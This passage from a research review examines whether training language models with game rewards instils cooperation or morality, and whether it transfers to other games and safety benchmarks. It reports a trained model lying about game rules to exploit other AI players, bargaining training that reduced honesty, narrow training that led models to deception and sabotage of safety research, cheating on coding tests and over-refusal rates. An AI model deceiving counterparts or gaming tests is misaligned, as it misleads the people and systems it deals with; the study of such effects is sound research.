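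Tennant and colleagues also prompted the untrained Gemma to be deontological or utilitarian. It still failed to give valid answers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a moral prompt would have worked as well as the training.

### Unlearning a selfish policy

In another experiment, Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma on the game reward for 500 episodes and then switched to the deontological or utilitarian reward for the other 500. They use "unlearning" to mean changing what the model prioritizes, not removing knowledge from it.

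The switch made the models more cooperative, both against tit-for-tat and against another learner. During training, they stayed less cooperative than models that had received a moral reward for all 1,000 episodes. But in later tests, which used new names for the actions, they played much like those models.

The gap during training may be weak evidence of how hard selfish habits are to unlearn, because the retrained models had only half as much moral training. It would be fairer to compare them with the purely moral models at episode 500. For practical purposes, it matters more whether the selfish policy would return quickly if someone restored the game reward, which Tennant and colleagues didn't try.

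### Learning a label instead of a rule

In the main training runs, action1 always meant cooperating. The order of the two names varied between prompts, but a model could still earn a high utilitarian reward by always answering "action1" without using the payoffs.

Tennant and colleagues tested for this by swapping the labels' meanings after training, so that action2 meant cooperating. The selfish models then appeared very moral because they kept choosing action2, and the models trained with moral rewards appeared worse. The researchers had also trained a selfish model with the labels reversed from the start, and it too learned to defect. This confirms that a model can learn to defect under either label, but not that it uses the payoffs to choose.

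An action's position in the payoff table mattered too. With the new names action3 and action4, the models' behaviour changed little when only the rows or only the columns were swapped. When both were swapped, selfish models cooperated about as often as they had previously defected. One remedy would be to randomise the labels and the table's layout in every episode, so that only the payoffs reliably predict the reward.

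### Two models that learn together

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models to maximise only their own points, but over a longer horizon. Each model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against itself, with payoffs of 5/3/1/0. Each move received credit for the points earned in that round and in later ones. The algorithm, a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each complete game with the average of several others that began under the same conditions.

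Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all started more cooperative than a purely greedy player in this game, and all drifted to greedy play. Counting rewards from future rounds wasn't enough to sustain cooperation, because ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player as part of a fixed environment. If neither player reliably punishes defection, each learns that defecting earns more reward, and neither player's update accounts for what the other will learn in response.

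Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which other researchers had developed for small neural networks. A move's advantage is how much better it turned out than the average for that point in the game. Ordinary training makes a move more likely in proportion to the player's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

credit for a move = own advantage + β × γ × other player's advantage × discounted sum of own earlier advantages

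The number β sets the strength of the new term, and γ gives less weight to rounds further back. Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, and there has been only one earlier round. Suppose also that cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the player and +2 for its partner, and defecting has the opposite effects. If the earlier round had an advantage of +1 for the player, the new term for cooperating is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.81.

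| Player's earlier round | Move now | Credit in ordinary training | Credit with Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went well (+1) | Cooperate | −0.5 | +0.31 |
| Went well (+1) | Defect | +0.5 | −0.31 |
| Went badly (−1) | Cooperate | −0.5 | −1.31 |
| Went badly (−1) | Defect | +0.5 | +1.31 |

The model learns to help a partner after good outcomes for itself and to hurt the partner after bad ones. The formula produces this reciprocity without an explicit rule for it. It follows from assuming that the other player tends to choose the moves it expects to bring the most reward, so a player can influence those choices through what it does next.

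In the prisoner's dilemma, models trained this way cooperated with each other and with a program that always cooperated. Against a program that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected. Prompting a Qwen model without this training to play tit-for-tat produced similar behaviour in this game, but not robust cooperation in two more complicated games about dividing items.

### Trust-and-Split

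Trust-and-Split, which Piche and colleagues designed, is the more demanding of those games. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, while the other values it at 1. They each send one message, then simultaneously state how many coins they want to keep. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Both hands and both requests then become public, which exposes any lies.

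The players earn the most together by revealing their hands honestly and giving every coin to the player who values it more. This earns 100 points a round, or an average of 50 per player, since each player is equally likely to have either role. If both players always ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

Piche and colleagues trained separate versions of Qwen-2.5-7B using the model's own points as the reward, using the sum of both players' points as a joint reward, and using Advantage Alignment. The joint reward is the utilitarian reward from the Gemma experiment, applied to a different game. The table gives average points per round.

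| Player's training | Partner's training | Player's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint points | Joint points | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint points | Own points | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Joint points | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Training on joint points works almost perfectly when both models receive it, but a model trained this way gets only 17.5 points against a selfish partner. A model trained with Advantage Alignment loses some of the gains from cooperation but is much better protected against selfish partners. It still took more than an equal share from partners that cooperated unconditionally, so the training doesn't make it especially kind.

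The average score was 41.6, but two of the eight training runs ended in constant greed. If those two scored 27.5 each, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum.

Piche and colleagues also froze one player and trained a new Qwen model to earn as much as possible against it. Against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, the new model began to win after about 50 training steps. One of its tactics was to claim falsely that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this claim and asked for fewer coins. Similar claims also deceived GPT-5 nano in a single training run. Both models were using low reasoning effort and might have detected the false claims at a higher setting. Against a frozen model trained with Advantage Alignment, the new model found no such exploit and learned to cooperate.

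The method is still fragile. All three attempts to train another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. Models also become greedy if β is too small, and if it is too large, they can increase the extra term by making moves that are bad for themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

### Training on bargaining

Newer experiments train models to bargain, which resembles an ultimatum game with several rounds of offers. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) trains Qwen3-8B either as buyer or seller against a fixed, untrained copy, or in both roles against itself. The buyer and seller exchange messages and name prices for up to six rounds. If the buyer's price meets or exceeds the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The reward is the model's own share of the possible gain, or zero if there is no deal.

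Suppose a seller would accept $1 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay up to $2. When only the buyer knew both limits, training the buyer moved the average price in its favour by 45% of the gap, or 45 cents here. When only the seller knew both, training the seller moved the average price in its favour by 35% or 47% of the gap, depending on the algorithm. With the 47% shift, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average on the deals it accepted.

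Honesty fell too, although it was not part of the reward. Another model, GPT-5.2, rated how truthful each player was about its limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness even against its own interest. The trained buyer's score fell by 0.35 points and the trained seller's by up to 0.72. The exact scores depend on which model judges, but a second judge ranked the experiments in almost the same order.

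As the model played against itself, prices moved in the seller's favour instead of towards a fair compromise, and fewer deals closed, which lost up to 14% of the possible gains. The drift was stronger in Trust-and-Split, where training each model on its own points also left the pair worse off.

A fixed partner makes training more stable, but the model may learn that partner's weaknesses. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes training a Qwen model against a fixed GPT-4.1, partly to keep the reward stable and partly to prevent two learners from settling into degenerate play. GPT-4.1 also bargained well enough to be a useful teacher. The resulting skill can carry over to other partners. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer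 that extracted more of the gain than models over ten times its size and remained effective against stronger sellers it hadn't met in training.

### Rewards or worked examples?

With a reward, the developer does not need to work out the right answers, but the training process must be able to observe whatever the reward depends on.

| Training method | What the developer specifies | What training has to observe |
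|---|---|---|
| Worked examples (Lu and colleagues) | A utility function, its weights and beliefs about other players | The payoffs of each game |
| Deontological reward | A rule about moves | The other player's previous move |
| Utilitarian reward | That everyone's points count equally | Both players' payoffs |
| Reward for own points | Nothing beyond the score | The model's own payoff |
| Advantage Alignment | The strength of the extra term | Both players' payoffs throughout the game |

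The deontological reward is probably the easiest of these moral rewards to apply outside a game, as Tennant and colleagues point out, because an agent often knows what the other side did last but not how much the other side valued the outcome. Someone still has to decide what counts as defecting, which the rules of a game define in advance. Advantage Alignment needs the other player's payoffs only during training. A company can supply them when it trains both sides in a simulation, but not when it trains against a rival's agent.

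Worked examples are easier to inspect than rewards. Someone reading the 400 answers that Lu and colleagues used could have noticed that most of those for the self-interested type were probably the same. A reward can look just as reasonable and still lead to behaviour that nobody intended, such as the false claims about scissors. The developer discovers such behaviour only by watching the trained model play, and may miss it if the test opponents never give the model a reason to lie.

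On the other hand, a model that copies examples can't easily become better than they are. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, compared the two approaches in an ultimatum game with counter-offers. Qwen-2.5-7B proposed splits to a fixed copy of itself. Its score was its share divided by half the pool, with a 10% reduction for each extra turn, so an equal split agreed at once scored 1. Before training it averaged 0.80. Supervised fine-tuning on all its own conversations that ended in agreement left it at 0.79, while their reinforcement-learning method raised it to 0.99. The supervised version had a handicap, since some of the deals it learned to imitate were poor. Fine-tuning on answers calculated from a formula, like those of Lu and colleagues, might have done better.

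In reinforcement learning, a model can't learn from a reward it never receives. The failed Gemma runs never produced a legal move, and Jiang and colleagues warn that a negotiator that almost always walks away would also learn nothing from their reward. They suggest training such a model on supervised examples first. The Qwen model that bargained with GPT-4.1 had supervised training first, and it also received some reward for following the protocol, so it could learn before it was able to close many deals.

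## Does behaviour learned in one game carry over to other games?

A model trained to cooperate in one game may cooperate in the next because it is applying a principle or out of habit. Researchers can tell the difference only in games where the principle and the habit call for different moves. For example, a model rewarded for the points both players earn together learns to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but it should defect in a game where the pair earns most when both choose the option called "defect". Transfer here means choosing the action that the trained principle recommends for the new payoffs, even if the model had learned to do the opposite.

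### Four new games for Gemma

Tennant and colleagues trained their Gemma models only on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then tested them on four other games against an opponent that moved at random.

- **Stag Hunt:** Mutual cooperation is best for both players, but someone who cooperates alone gets nothing.
- **Chicken:** This is the Hawk-Dove game, in which mutual defection is the worst result.
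- **Bach or Stravinsky:** Two people want to go to the same concert but prefer different composers. "Cooperate" and "defect" are just names for the two concerts.
- **Defective Coordination:** The players again need to match, but they get 4 points each for matching on "defect" and only 1 each for matching on "cooperate".

The results were measured as moral regret, which is the highest moral reward available in a game minus the reward the model received. The table shows the two players' combined points in one round, which is the utilitarian model's reward. The last two columns are averages against a random opponent.

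| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect | Model always cooperates | Model always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

Only Defective Coordination tests whether a model has learned the principle or just a habit of cooperating. Cooperating is the better policy in Stag Hunt and Chicken, and it makes no difference in Bach or Stravinsky.

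The utilitarian model cooperated almost all the time in every game. It therefore had less utilitarian regret than the other models in most games, but it did badly in Defective Coordination, where defecting would have earned more for the model itself and four times as much for the pair.

Tennant and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a general bias towards mutual cooperation, because it was always best during training, or that the model may be unable to take the opponent's previous move into account. The first explanation fits better, because defecting is the best policy in Defective Coordination regardless of a random opponent's previous move.

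Regret is also a rather crude measure, because it depends on the opponent's moves as well as the model's. A model that always cooperates in Stag Hunt is following the best policy, but it averages 2.5 points below the maximum of 8 because the opponent defects half the time. Higher regret in Stag Hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma therefore doesn't mean the model chose worse.

### The rule against betraying a cooperator

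The deontological model did better. It had learned not to defect against a player who had just cooperated, and it almost never broke this rule in any of the new games. It mostly defected after a defection, so it wasn't cooperating all the time.

The rule is easier to carry over than a concern for joint welfare, because the reply to cooperation is the same in every game, whatever the payoffs. A model can therefore follow it perfectly without reading the payoff table. In Defective Coordination, choosing "defect" betrays nobody and is best for both players. If the model had learned why betrayal is wrong, it would have ignored the rule there, but it followed the rule and both players earned fewer points.

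Low regret under this rule doesn't even show that a model has learned the rule. The utilitarian model had about as little deontological regret as the deontological one, because a player who always cooperates can never betray a cooperator.

### Did the models read the payoffs?

When Tennant and colleagues tested the models with "action3" for cooperating and "action4" for defecting, the results resembled those with the names used in training. The models also made very similar choices when the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma appeared as sentences instead of a table.

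But the models kept choosing the trained names even after the researchers swapped the names' meanings. In the printed version of that test, cooperation was still in the first row and column of the table, so the models seem to have followed the familiar name rather than the position. With unfamiliar names, they relied partly on position, as the reversed payoff tables showed.

Another test removed the payoffs. The prompt mentioned a game with another agent and asked the model to choose action3 or action4. Nothing in the prompt made either action cooperative, but the deontological model was very likely to choose action3. Tennant and colleagues accept that the model may simply have learned to pick the lower-numbered action.

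The test prompts may also have misled the models. In all five printed prompts, the model played action4 last time and got 4 points, while the opponent played action3 and got 0. This is correct for the prisoner's dilemma but contradicts the payoff table in each of the other games. In Defective Coordination, for example, both players would have got 0 points. This may be only a copying error in the appendix, but if the models were given these prompts, they had some reason to treat every game as the prisoner's dilemma.

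*MoralReason* (2025) objects more broadly that the test games are too similar to the training game to prove that the moral strategies generalise. This is a fair criticism of the successes, but the similarity makes the failure in Defective Coordination more informative, because the model failed even though the prompt had the same format as in training.

Reciprocity might carry over to other games better than unconditional cooperation, but Piche and colleagues didn't test this in their Advantage Alignment experiments. They trained models separately for each of three games and tested them only in the game they had learned.

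### From the dilemma to the trust game

Lu and colleagues changed the structure of the game more between training and testing than Tennant and colleagues did. They trained both versions of GPT-4o only on the sequential prisoner's dilemma, then had them play the trust and ultimatum games from Tilburg. The table shows how often each model gave back as trustee.

| Payoffs | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested model | Kantian model | Formula for the Kantian type |
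|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/50/30/20 | 86% | 40% | 30% | Keep |
| 90/50/30/10 | 88% | 82% | 100% | Keep |
| 80/60/30/20 | 100% | 24% | 100% | Give back |
| 90/60/30/10 | 98% | 66% | 100% | Give back |
| 80/70/30/20 | 100% | 36% | 100% | Give back |
| 90/70/30/10 | 98% | 82% | 100% | Give back |

A self-interested trustee should always keep the money. Training reduced how often the self-interested model gave money back from 95% to 55% on average, about halfway to zero. The model gave back more often when keeping the money paid 90 points (77%) than when it paid 80 (33%). Self-interest gives no reason to do this, and people in Tilburg did the opposite, giving back less often when keeping the money paid more.

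As investor, this model always invested. This was reasonable given its own estimates of how often trustees give back, except in the game with payoffs of 90/50/30/10. There its estimate was 46%, which gave investing an expected value of 28.4 points, slightly less than the guaranteed 30 for not investing.

The Kantian model gave back 88% of the time, but this is weak evidence of transfer because GPT-4o did so even more often before training. The two games where R is 50 are the informative ones. If both players always invested and always kept everything, each could expect the average of T and S, which is 50 in all six games. If both always gave back, each would get R. When R is also 50, the Kantian payoff is the same either way, so the Kantian type follows self-interest and keeps the money.

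At 80/50/30/20, the trained model did mostly keep it. The rate of giving back fell from 86% to 30%, against both GPT-4o's earlier habit and the usual answer in the training examples, which was to repay cooperation. But at 90/50/30/10, where the formula favours keeping by a wider margin, the model gave back every time. It had learned something that went beyond being nice, but it wasn't applying the formula consistently. (The contradiction in the published trust game prompt affects these figures too, so they need some caution.)

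### From the dilemma to the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is a simpler test for the responder because both types should accept every offer. Accepting always gives the self-interested type more than the 10 points it would get by rejecting. For the Kantian type, rejecting lowers its own payoff and can never raise the Kantian payoff. The table shows how often each model accepted the unequal split.

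| Payoffs | Points lost by rejecting | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested model | Kantian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/50/40/10 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 65/50/35/10 | 25 | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| 70/50/30/10 | 20 | 100% | 96% | 66% |
| 75/50/25/10 | 15 | 100% | 24% | 60% |
| 80/50/20/10 | 10 | 96% | 14% | 26% |
| 85/50/15/10 | 5 | 54% | 0% | 2% |

Both models failed and did worse than GPT-4o had before training. The self-interested model accepted only 24%, 14% and 0% of the three least equal offers, although accepting any of them would have earned it more points than rejecting. The responder moves last, so a self-interested player gains nothing by turning down points, whatever it believes about the other player. Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe the model's average acceptance rate of 56% as high and consistent with its beliefs.

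The self-interested model's rejections look like envy. A player with an envy weight between 0.3 and 0.5 and no guilt or Kantian concern would accept the first three offers in the table and reject the last three, which is almost exactly what this model did. But Lu and colleagues estimated its envy weight at −0.03 from all eighteen games. Its play in the dilemma probably lowered the estimate, because it always cooperated first there, and an envious player would avoid that risk of finishing behind. A single set of weights can therefore poorly describe a model that behaves differently in different games.

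The Kantian model rejected a third of the 60/40 offers, which left it 30 points worse off each time. Lu and colleagues had said that a Kantian player would offer the unequal split and accept anything, but their Kantian model always offered the equal split and accepted only 49% of unequal offers.

The equal offers are easier to justify than the rejections. An accepted unequal split and an equal split both average 50 points across the two roles, so the choice between them depends on the proposer's expected earnings. The Kantian model expected many responders to reject the unequal split, and by its own estimates the equal split earned more in all six games. But the version trained without identity cues also always offered the equal split, which doesn't fit the formula because that version expected most responders to accept the unequal one.

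The self-interested model's habit of cooperating first may also have carried over. When it moved first, it invested in every session of the trust game and offered the equal split in every session of the ultimatum game. Lu and colleagues record both moves as 1, the same code they use for cooperation. If the test prompts also used this code, the model may just have been repeating the 1 it had learned to start with.

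### Fifteen games and 49 small models

Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, tested transfer much more broadly. They fine-tuned 49 open models with at most 3 billion parameters, training a separate copy of every model on each of fifteen games, with 20,000 examples per game. They then tested every copy on all fifteen games. The target answers came from a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot version of each game. The payoffs, the letters naming the actions and the order of the actions varied, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising a name or a position.

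Training on the prisoner's dilemma carried over well to two games called Deadlock and Compromise, and training on either of those helped with the other two. In all three games, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Training on the prisoner's dilemma gave no meaningful improvement in the harmony game, where cooperating always gives the higher payoff, and training on harmony didn't help with the prisoner's dilemma either.

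Caiata and colleagues explain this as a clash between a policy of self-interest and a policy of cooperation. But in the harmony game, cooperating is also the self-interested choice, so models that had learned from the prisoner's dilemma to pick whichever action earned them more points would have cooperated. The models must have learned something narrower, possibly to choose the action that never leaves them with fewer points than the other player. That action is defecting in all four games. Caiata and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

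Some of the apparent transfer may also come from the scoring. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to each action with the equilibrium probabilities, and more than half of the games had an equilibrium in which players randomise. One of the best games to train on was Pure Coordination, where the desired answer is always 50/50. A model that learns to give 50/50 in every game, regardless of the payoffs, will score well in other games that call for randomising. It will also improve in games with a single right answer if it used to be confidently wrong, because with two actions its squared error falls from 1 to 0.25.

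The pair of games explained 77% of the variation in transfer, while the choice of model explained only 3%. This suggests that the results aren't specific to one model, at least among small models.

### Lessons in the prompt

Experience in one game can also make a model play worse in another. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, put groups of four models through a curriculum of progressively harder games: a three-round prisoner's dilemma for two players, a four-player version, a short public goods game, and finally a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers added to the models' next prompts. The models' weights never changed, so this was learning from context, unlike the training discussed so far.

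| Preparation for the final game | Average payoff in tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| All the earlier games, in random order | 182.0 |
| Full curriculum | 153.6 |
| Full curriculum with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full curriculum reduced payoffs by 27.4%. Most of the harm came from the lessons, because payoffs were much higher when Madmoun and Lahlou replaced them with neutral advice, such as considering the options carefully. They call the problem "learned pessimism". One model, for example, cited the lesson from the four-player dilemma as a reason to defect from the first round, although the final game was longer and allowed punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou found such reasoning in 62% of the traces they coded from the full curriculum, and in fewer than 5% of those with neutral advice.

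Pessimism about cooperation explains the result only in part. Each player received 20 tokens per round, so members of a group that contributed nothing and punished nobody would each have earned 200 tokens over ten rounds. Contributions can only raise a group's average. If the table gives ten-round totals, as it appears to, groups that averaged 153.6 must have lost a good deal to punishment. The models had apparently learned to punish as well as to defect. Madmoun and Lahlou also warn that their curriculum began with games where defecting is rational, and that starting with coordination games might have worked better.

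### Is there a shared mechanism?

One reason to expect some transfer is that a model may use the same internal features in several games. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied Llama-3.1-8B in the dictator game. They built a steering vector from the difference in the model's internal activity between prompts that described it as generous and prompts that described it as selfish. Adding this vector while the model answers pushes it towards generosity, and subtracting it pushes it towards selfishness, without any training.

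The vector also worked in games that hadn't been used to build it. In a trust game, the model's average investment rose from 16% of its money to 43% with the vector added, and fell to 3% with it subtracted. Contributions to a public good rose and fell in the same way. Answers to three numerical reasoning puzzles hardly changed, so the vector wasn't just making every number larger.

But the effect doesn't look like a concern for joint welfare. In one version of the dictator game, adding the vector increased giving even though the recipient got only a quarter of what the model gave up. In the ultimatum game, it raised both the model's offers and the smallest offer the model would accept. A responder who demands more will reject more often, which can leave both players worse off. The Kantian version of GPT-4o may have changed in a similar way, if its training strengthened a general preference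 for equal outcomes, but nobody has examined that model's internal activity.

### Principle or habit?

The Kantian model's behaviour is the best evidence of a learned principle. The model began to keep the money when the payoffs were 80/50/30/20, and it repaid cooperation less often in the dilemma with payoffs of 90/45/15/10. GPT-4o's previous behaviour would have led to the opposite choice in both cases. But the evidence is thin, because the model didn't make the same adjustment in closely related games.

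The utilitarian Gemma model's play in Defective Coordination is the clearest case of a habit, and the self-interested GPT-4o's first moves are probably habit too. The deontological model carried its rule into new games, but the rule ignores payoffs, so we can't tell from this whether the model understands them. The rejected offers in the ultimatum game are harder to classify. They look like a side effect of the training, because GPT-4o had accepted nearly all of those offers before training and neither target type would reject them.

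Newer models might give a clearer answer. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Unlike GPT-4o, a model that starts by defecting would have to change its play in most of the Tilburg dilemmas to match the Kantian type. Researchers could then check whether it still accepts an unequal offer, or defects when that is better for everyone.

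## Does it carry over to tasks that are not games?

Few people need a language model that is good at the prisoner's dilemma, so training on games is worthwhile mainly if it also changes how a model answers questions, responds to dangerous requests or handles other people's affairs. Chen and colleagues think there is some evidence of this from the two versions of GPT-4o that Lu and colleagues trained on prisoner's dilemmas. They say that much testing remains to be done.

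### Four safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. In the table, 1 is the best possible score.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Whether a model withholds harmful help when the prompt contains a jailbreak, a trick for getting round its safety training | 0.22 | 0.84 |
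| BBQ, clear questions | Whether it answers from the facts in a short scenario and not from a stereotype | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| XSTest | Whether it helps with harmless requests that merely sound dangerous | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | Whether its short factual answers are right | 0.36 | 0.37 |

For StrongREJECT, Lu and colleagues combined each of 100 harmful requests with several jailbreaks. The score counts only the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks for each request, so the trained model's 0.84 is a good result against strong attacks. OpenAI's o1, which had dedicated safety training, scored 0.88. A model can do well on this test by refusing everything, so XSTest checks whether it still answers harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The trained model helped with 96% of them.

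BBQ also includes questions that the scenario doesn't give enough information to answer. The trained model correctly chose "unknown" for 97% of these. When it picked a person, it went against the stereotype 57% of the time, which Lu and colleagues describe as "far more likely" than following it. But the 57% comes from only about 3% of the answers, and choosing at random would give 50%.

The flat SimpleQA score suggests that the training did little damage to the model's factual knowledge. *The Memory Curse* found something similar after fine-tuning Mistral-7B on reasoning about a public goods game. Mistral's mathematics score rose by 2.3%, and its general knowledge and coding scores stayed about the same.

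### What caused the gain?

A rise from 0.22 to 0.84 is remarkable for 400 examples that have nothing to do with crime, weapons or refusing requests. Chen and colleagues attribute it to Kantian fine-tuning, but the result can't show that Kantian preferences contributed. Lu and colleagues give scores for only one "fine-tuned model" and don't say which type it was. They report no separate score for the self-interested model, and none for a control model trained on neutral examples in the same format, such as 400 arithmetic problems with worked solutions.

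The self-interested model would be an especially good comparison because it learned from the same number of examples about the same game. If it also scored about 0.84, the cause would have to be something the two training sets share.

One possible explanation is that the training gave GPT-4o practice in writing out a calculation before answering. A model that stops to analyse a request may be more likely to notice that the request is harmful. Another is that the training made the model slightly worse at following complicated instructions. StrongREJECT measures how harmful a reply is, so a confused or irrelevant reply to a jailbreak counts as safe. The XSTest and SimpleQA results show that the model could still handle simple requests, but jailbreaks are often much more convoluted. Reading the 100 sets of replies would show whether the model was refusing, misunderstanding or calculating payoffs.

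The scores before and after training may not be comparable either. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they tested the other models themselves or copied published scores. Chen and colleagues credit the 0.88 for o1 to an OpenAI paper, which suggests that at least some scores are copies. The SimpleQA results also suggest this. Lu and colleagues say they count only questions that a model tried to answer, so the shares of right and wrong answers should add up to 1. The shares for their own model add up to 0.99 (0.37 and 0.62), but those for o1 add up to 0.87 (0.46 and 0.41), so the o1 shares were probably calculated differently. If the 0.22 for GPT-4o also comes from elsewhere, the gain could partly reflect a different set of requests, jailbreaks or grading instructions.

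### Narrow training can have broad effects

Training on one kind of task could plausibly change a model's answers to unrelated requests. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could lead it to misbehave in ways unrelated to code. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes this and related research, in which narrow training led to harmful advice, deception and sabotage of safety research. One explanation is that, along with the narrow task, the model learns to act like the kind of character who would do it, and that character behaves badly elsewhere too.

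Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the same effect occurs with good behaviour. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations about health and rewarded the model for traits such as honesty and caution in those conversations. A second model had the same amount of training, using only the usual data. The first model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with 14 of these gains statistically significant, and did significantly worse on one. On a test of whether models cheat when given impossible coding tasks, the score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

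They also ran the kind of control that the GPT-4o experiment lacked, using conversations from many fields, including health. They rewarded one model for the beneficial traits and another, trained on the same conversations, for being generally helpful and following instructions. The first improved significantly on seven of ten tests and the second on none, so the gains came from what they rewarded and not just from the conversations.

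More frequent refusals could have produced some of the gains. In alignment tests, the model trained with the beneficial rewards refused 23.9% of the time, and the model with the usual training refused 13.2% of the time. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at prompts that neither model refused, the model trained with the beneficial rewards still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

Chen and colleagues cite the insecure code and health conversation experiments as consistent with broad transfer from games. That is fair, but neither experiment used games. In the health conversations, the model had to be truthful with someone who might come to harm, which is much closer to a safety test than choosing LEFT or RIGHT for points. The health result therefore does not show that 400 prisoner's dilemmas had a similar effect.

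### Does selfish play make a model worse elsewhere?

If training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave more widely, training it to exploit other players might too. The used-car bargaining experiments found that rewarding selfish success reduced honesty, but they measured honesty only within the bargaining.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) trained three models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat and then tested them outside games. The selfish versions were rewarded only for their own points. Others also received either a moral reward for their moves, as in the Gemma experiments by Tennant and colleagues, or a reward based on how Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated their moral reasoning.

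The first test had 200 questions from ETHICS, a benchmark that asks for yes-or-no moral judgements. The second had 30 stories about topics like corruption and whistleblowing, each with four possible actions. A lower score on the stories means the model chose actions that were less harmful, deceptive or selfish.

| Training | Gemma 2 (27B): ETHICS | Gemma 2 (27B): stories | Gemma 2 (9B): ETHICS | Gemma 2 (9B): stories | Llama 3.1 (8B): ETHICS | Llama 3.1 (8B): stories |
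|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.048 | 81.0% | 0.050 | 62.5% | 0.086 |
| Own points only | 77.5% | 0.046 | 81.0% | 0.083 | 63.5% | 0.069 |
| Moral reward for moves | 66.5% | 0.035 | 83.0% | 0.072 | 63.0% | 0.065 |
| Moral reward for reasoning | 66.5% | 0.032 | 83.5% | 0.067 | 62.5% | 0.072 |

Selfish training barely changed the largest model. The 9-billion-parameter model chose somewhat worse actions in the stories afterwards, but the versions trained with moral rewards did too, so selfish training probably wasn't the cause. There were only 30 stories, so different choices in a few of them could also account for much of the change.

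More worryingly, both moral rewards lowered the largest model's accuracy on ETHICS by 11.5 percentage points, or 23 more wrong answers out of 200. Singh checked that the model still gave clear yes-or-no answers, so its judgements had changed and not just its formatting. Its choices in the stories improved a little, from an already low 0.048 to 0.032 or 0.035, so a model can apparently choose better actions while getting worse at saying whether an action is wrong.

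This is only weak reassurance about selfish training. Each run lasted at most 200 episodes, and longer training might do more damage. Selfish play may also differ from writing insecure code, because defecting is a normal move in a game whose rules both players know, while someone who receives insecure code may be in danger without knowing it. A model that learns to defect may therefore be less likely to take on a malicious character. One test would be to train a model to win by lying to its opponent and then see whether it lies to users.

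Singh also found that both moral rewards made the largest model more resistant to prompts telling it to adopt an immoral persona, while a random reward did not have this effect in a follow-up experiment. This makes it more plausible that moral training on games could help against jailbreaks, but the GPT-4o experiment still needs its own control.

### Self-driving cars

Lu and colleagues next gave GPT-4o and both trained models questions about a car that can't avoid a fatal crash. They took the questions from surveys that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan published in 2016. The models often refused to answer at first, so the researchers added a message explaining that the situations were hypothetical and part of a research project. Each model then answered every survey 200 times.

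In one survey, the car can stay on course and kill ten pedestrians, or swerve and kill its passenger, who is either the respondent or somebody else. In another, there are twenty pedestrians, and the respondent is in the car with either a family member or a coworker. This second survey also asks how willing respondents would be to buy a car that always saves the most lives, and how willing to buy one that always protects its passengers.

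In the first survey, all three models said every time that swerving was the moral choice, while 74 to 79% of people did. The table gives their answers to the other main questions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Question | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested model | Kantian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it right to save more lives? Alone in the car | 76 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Is it right to save more lives? Someone else in the car | 74 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
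| Is it right to save more lives? With a family member | 60 | 96 | 100 | 94 |
| Is it right to save more lives? With a coworker | 66 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
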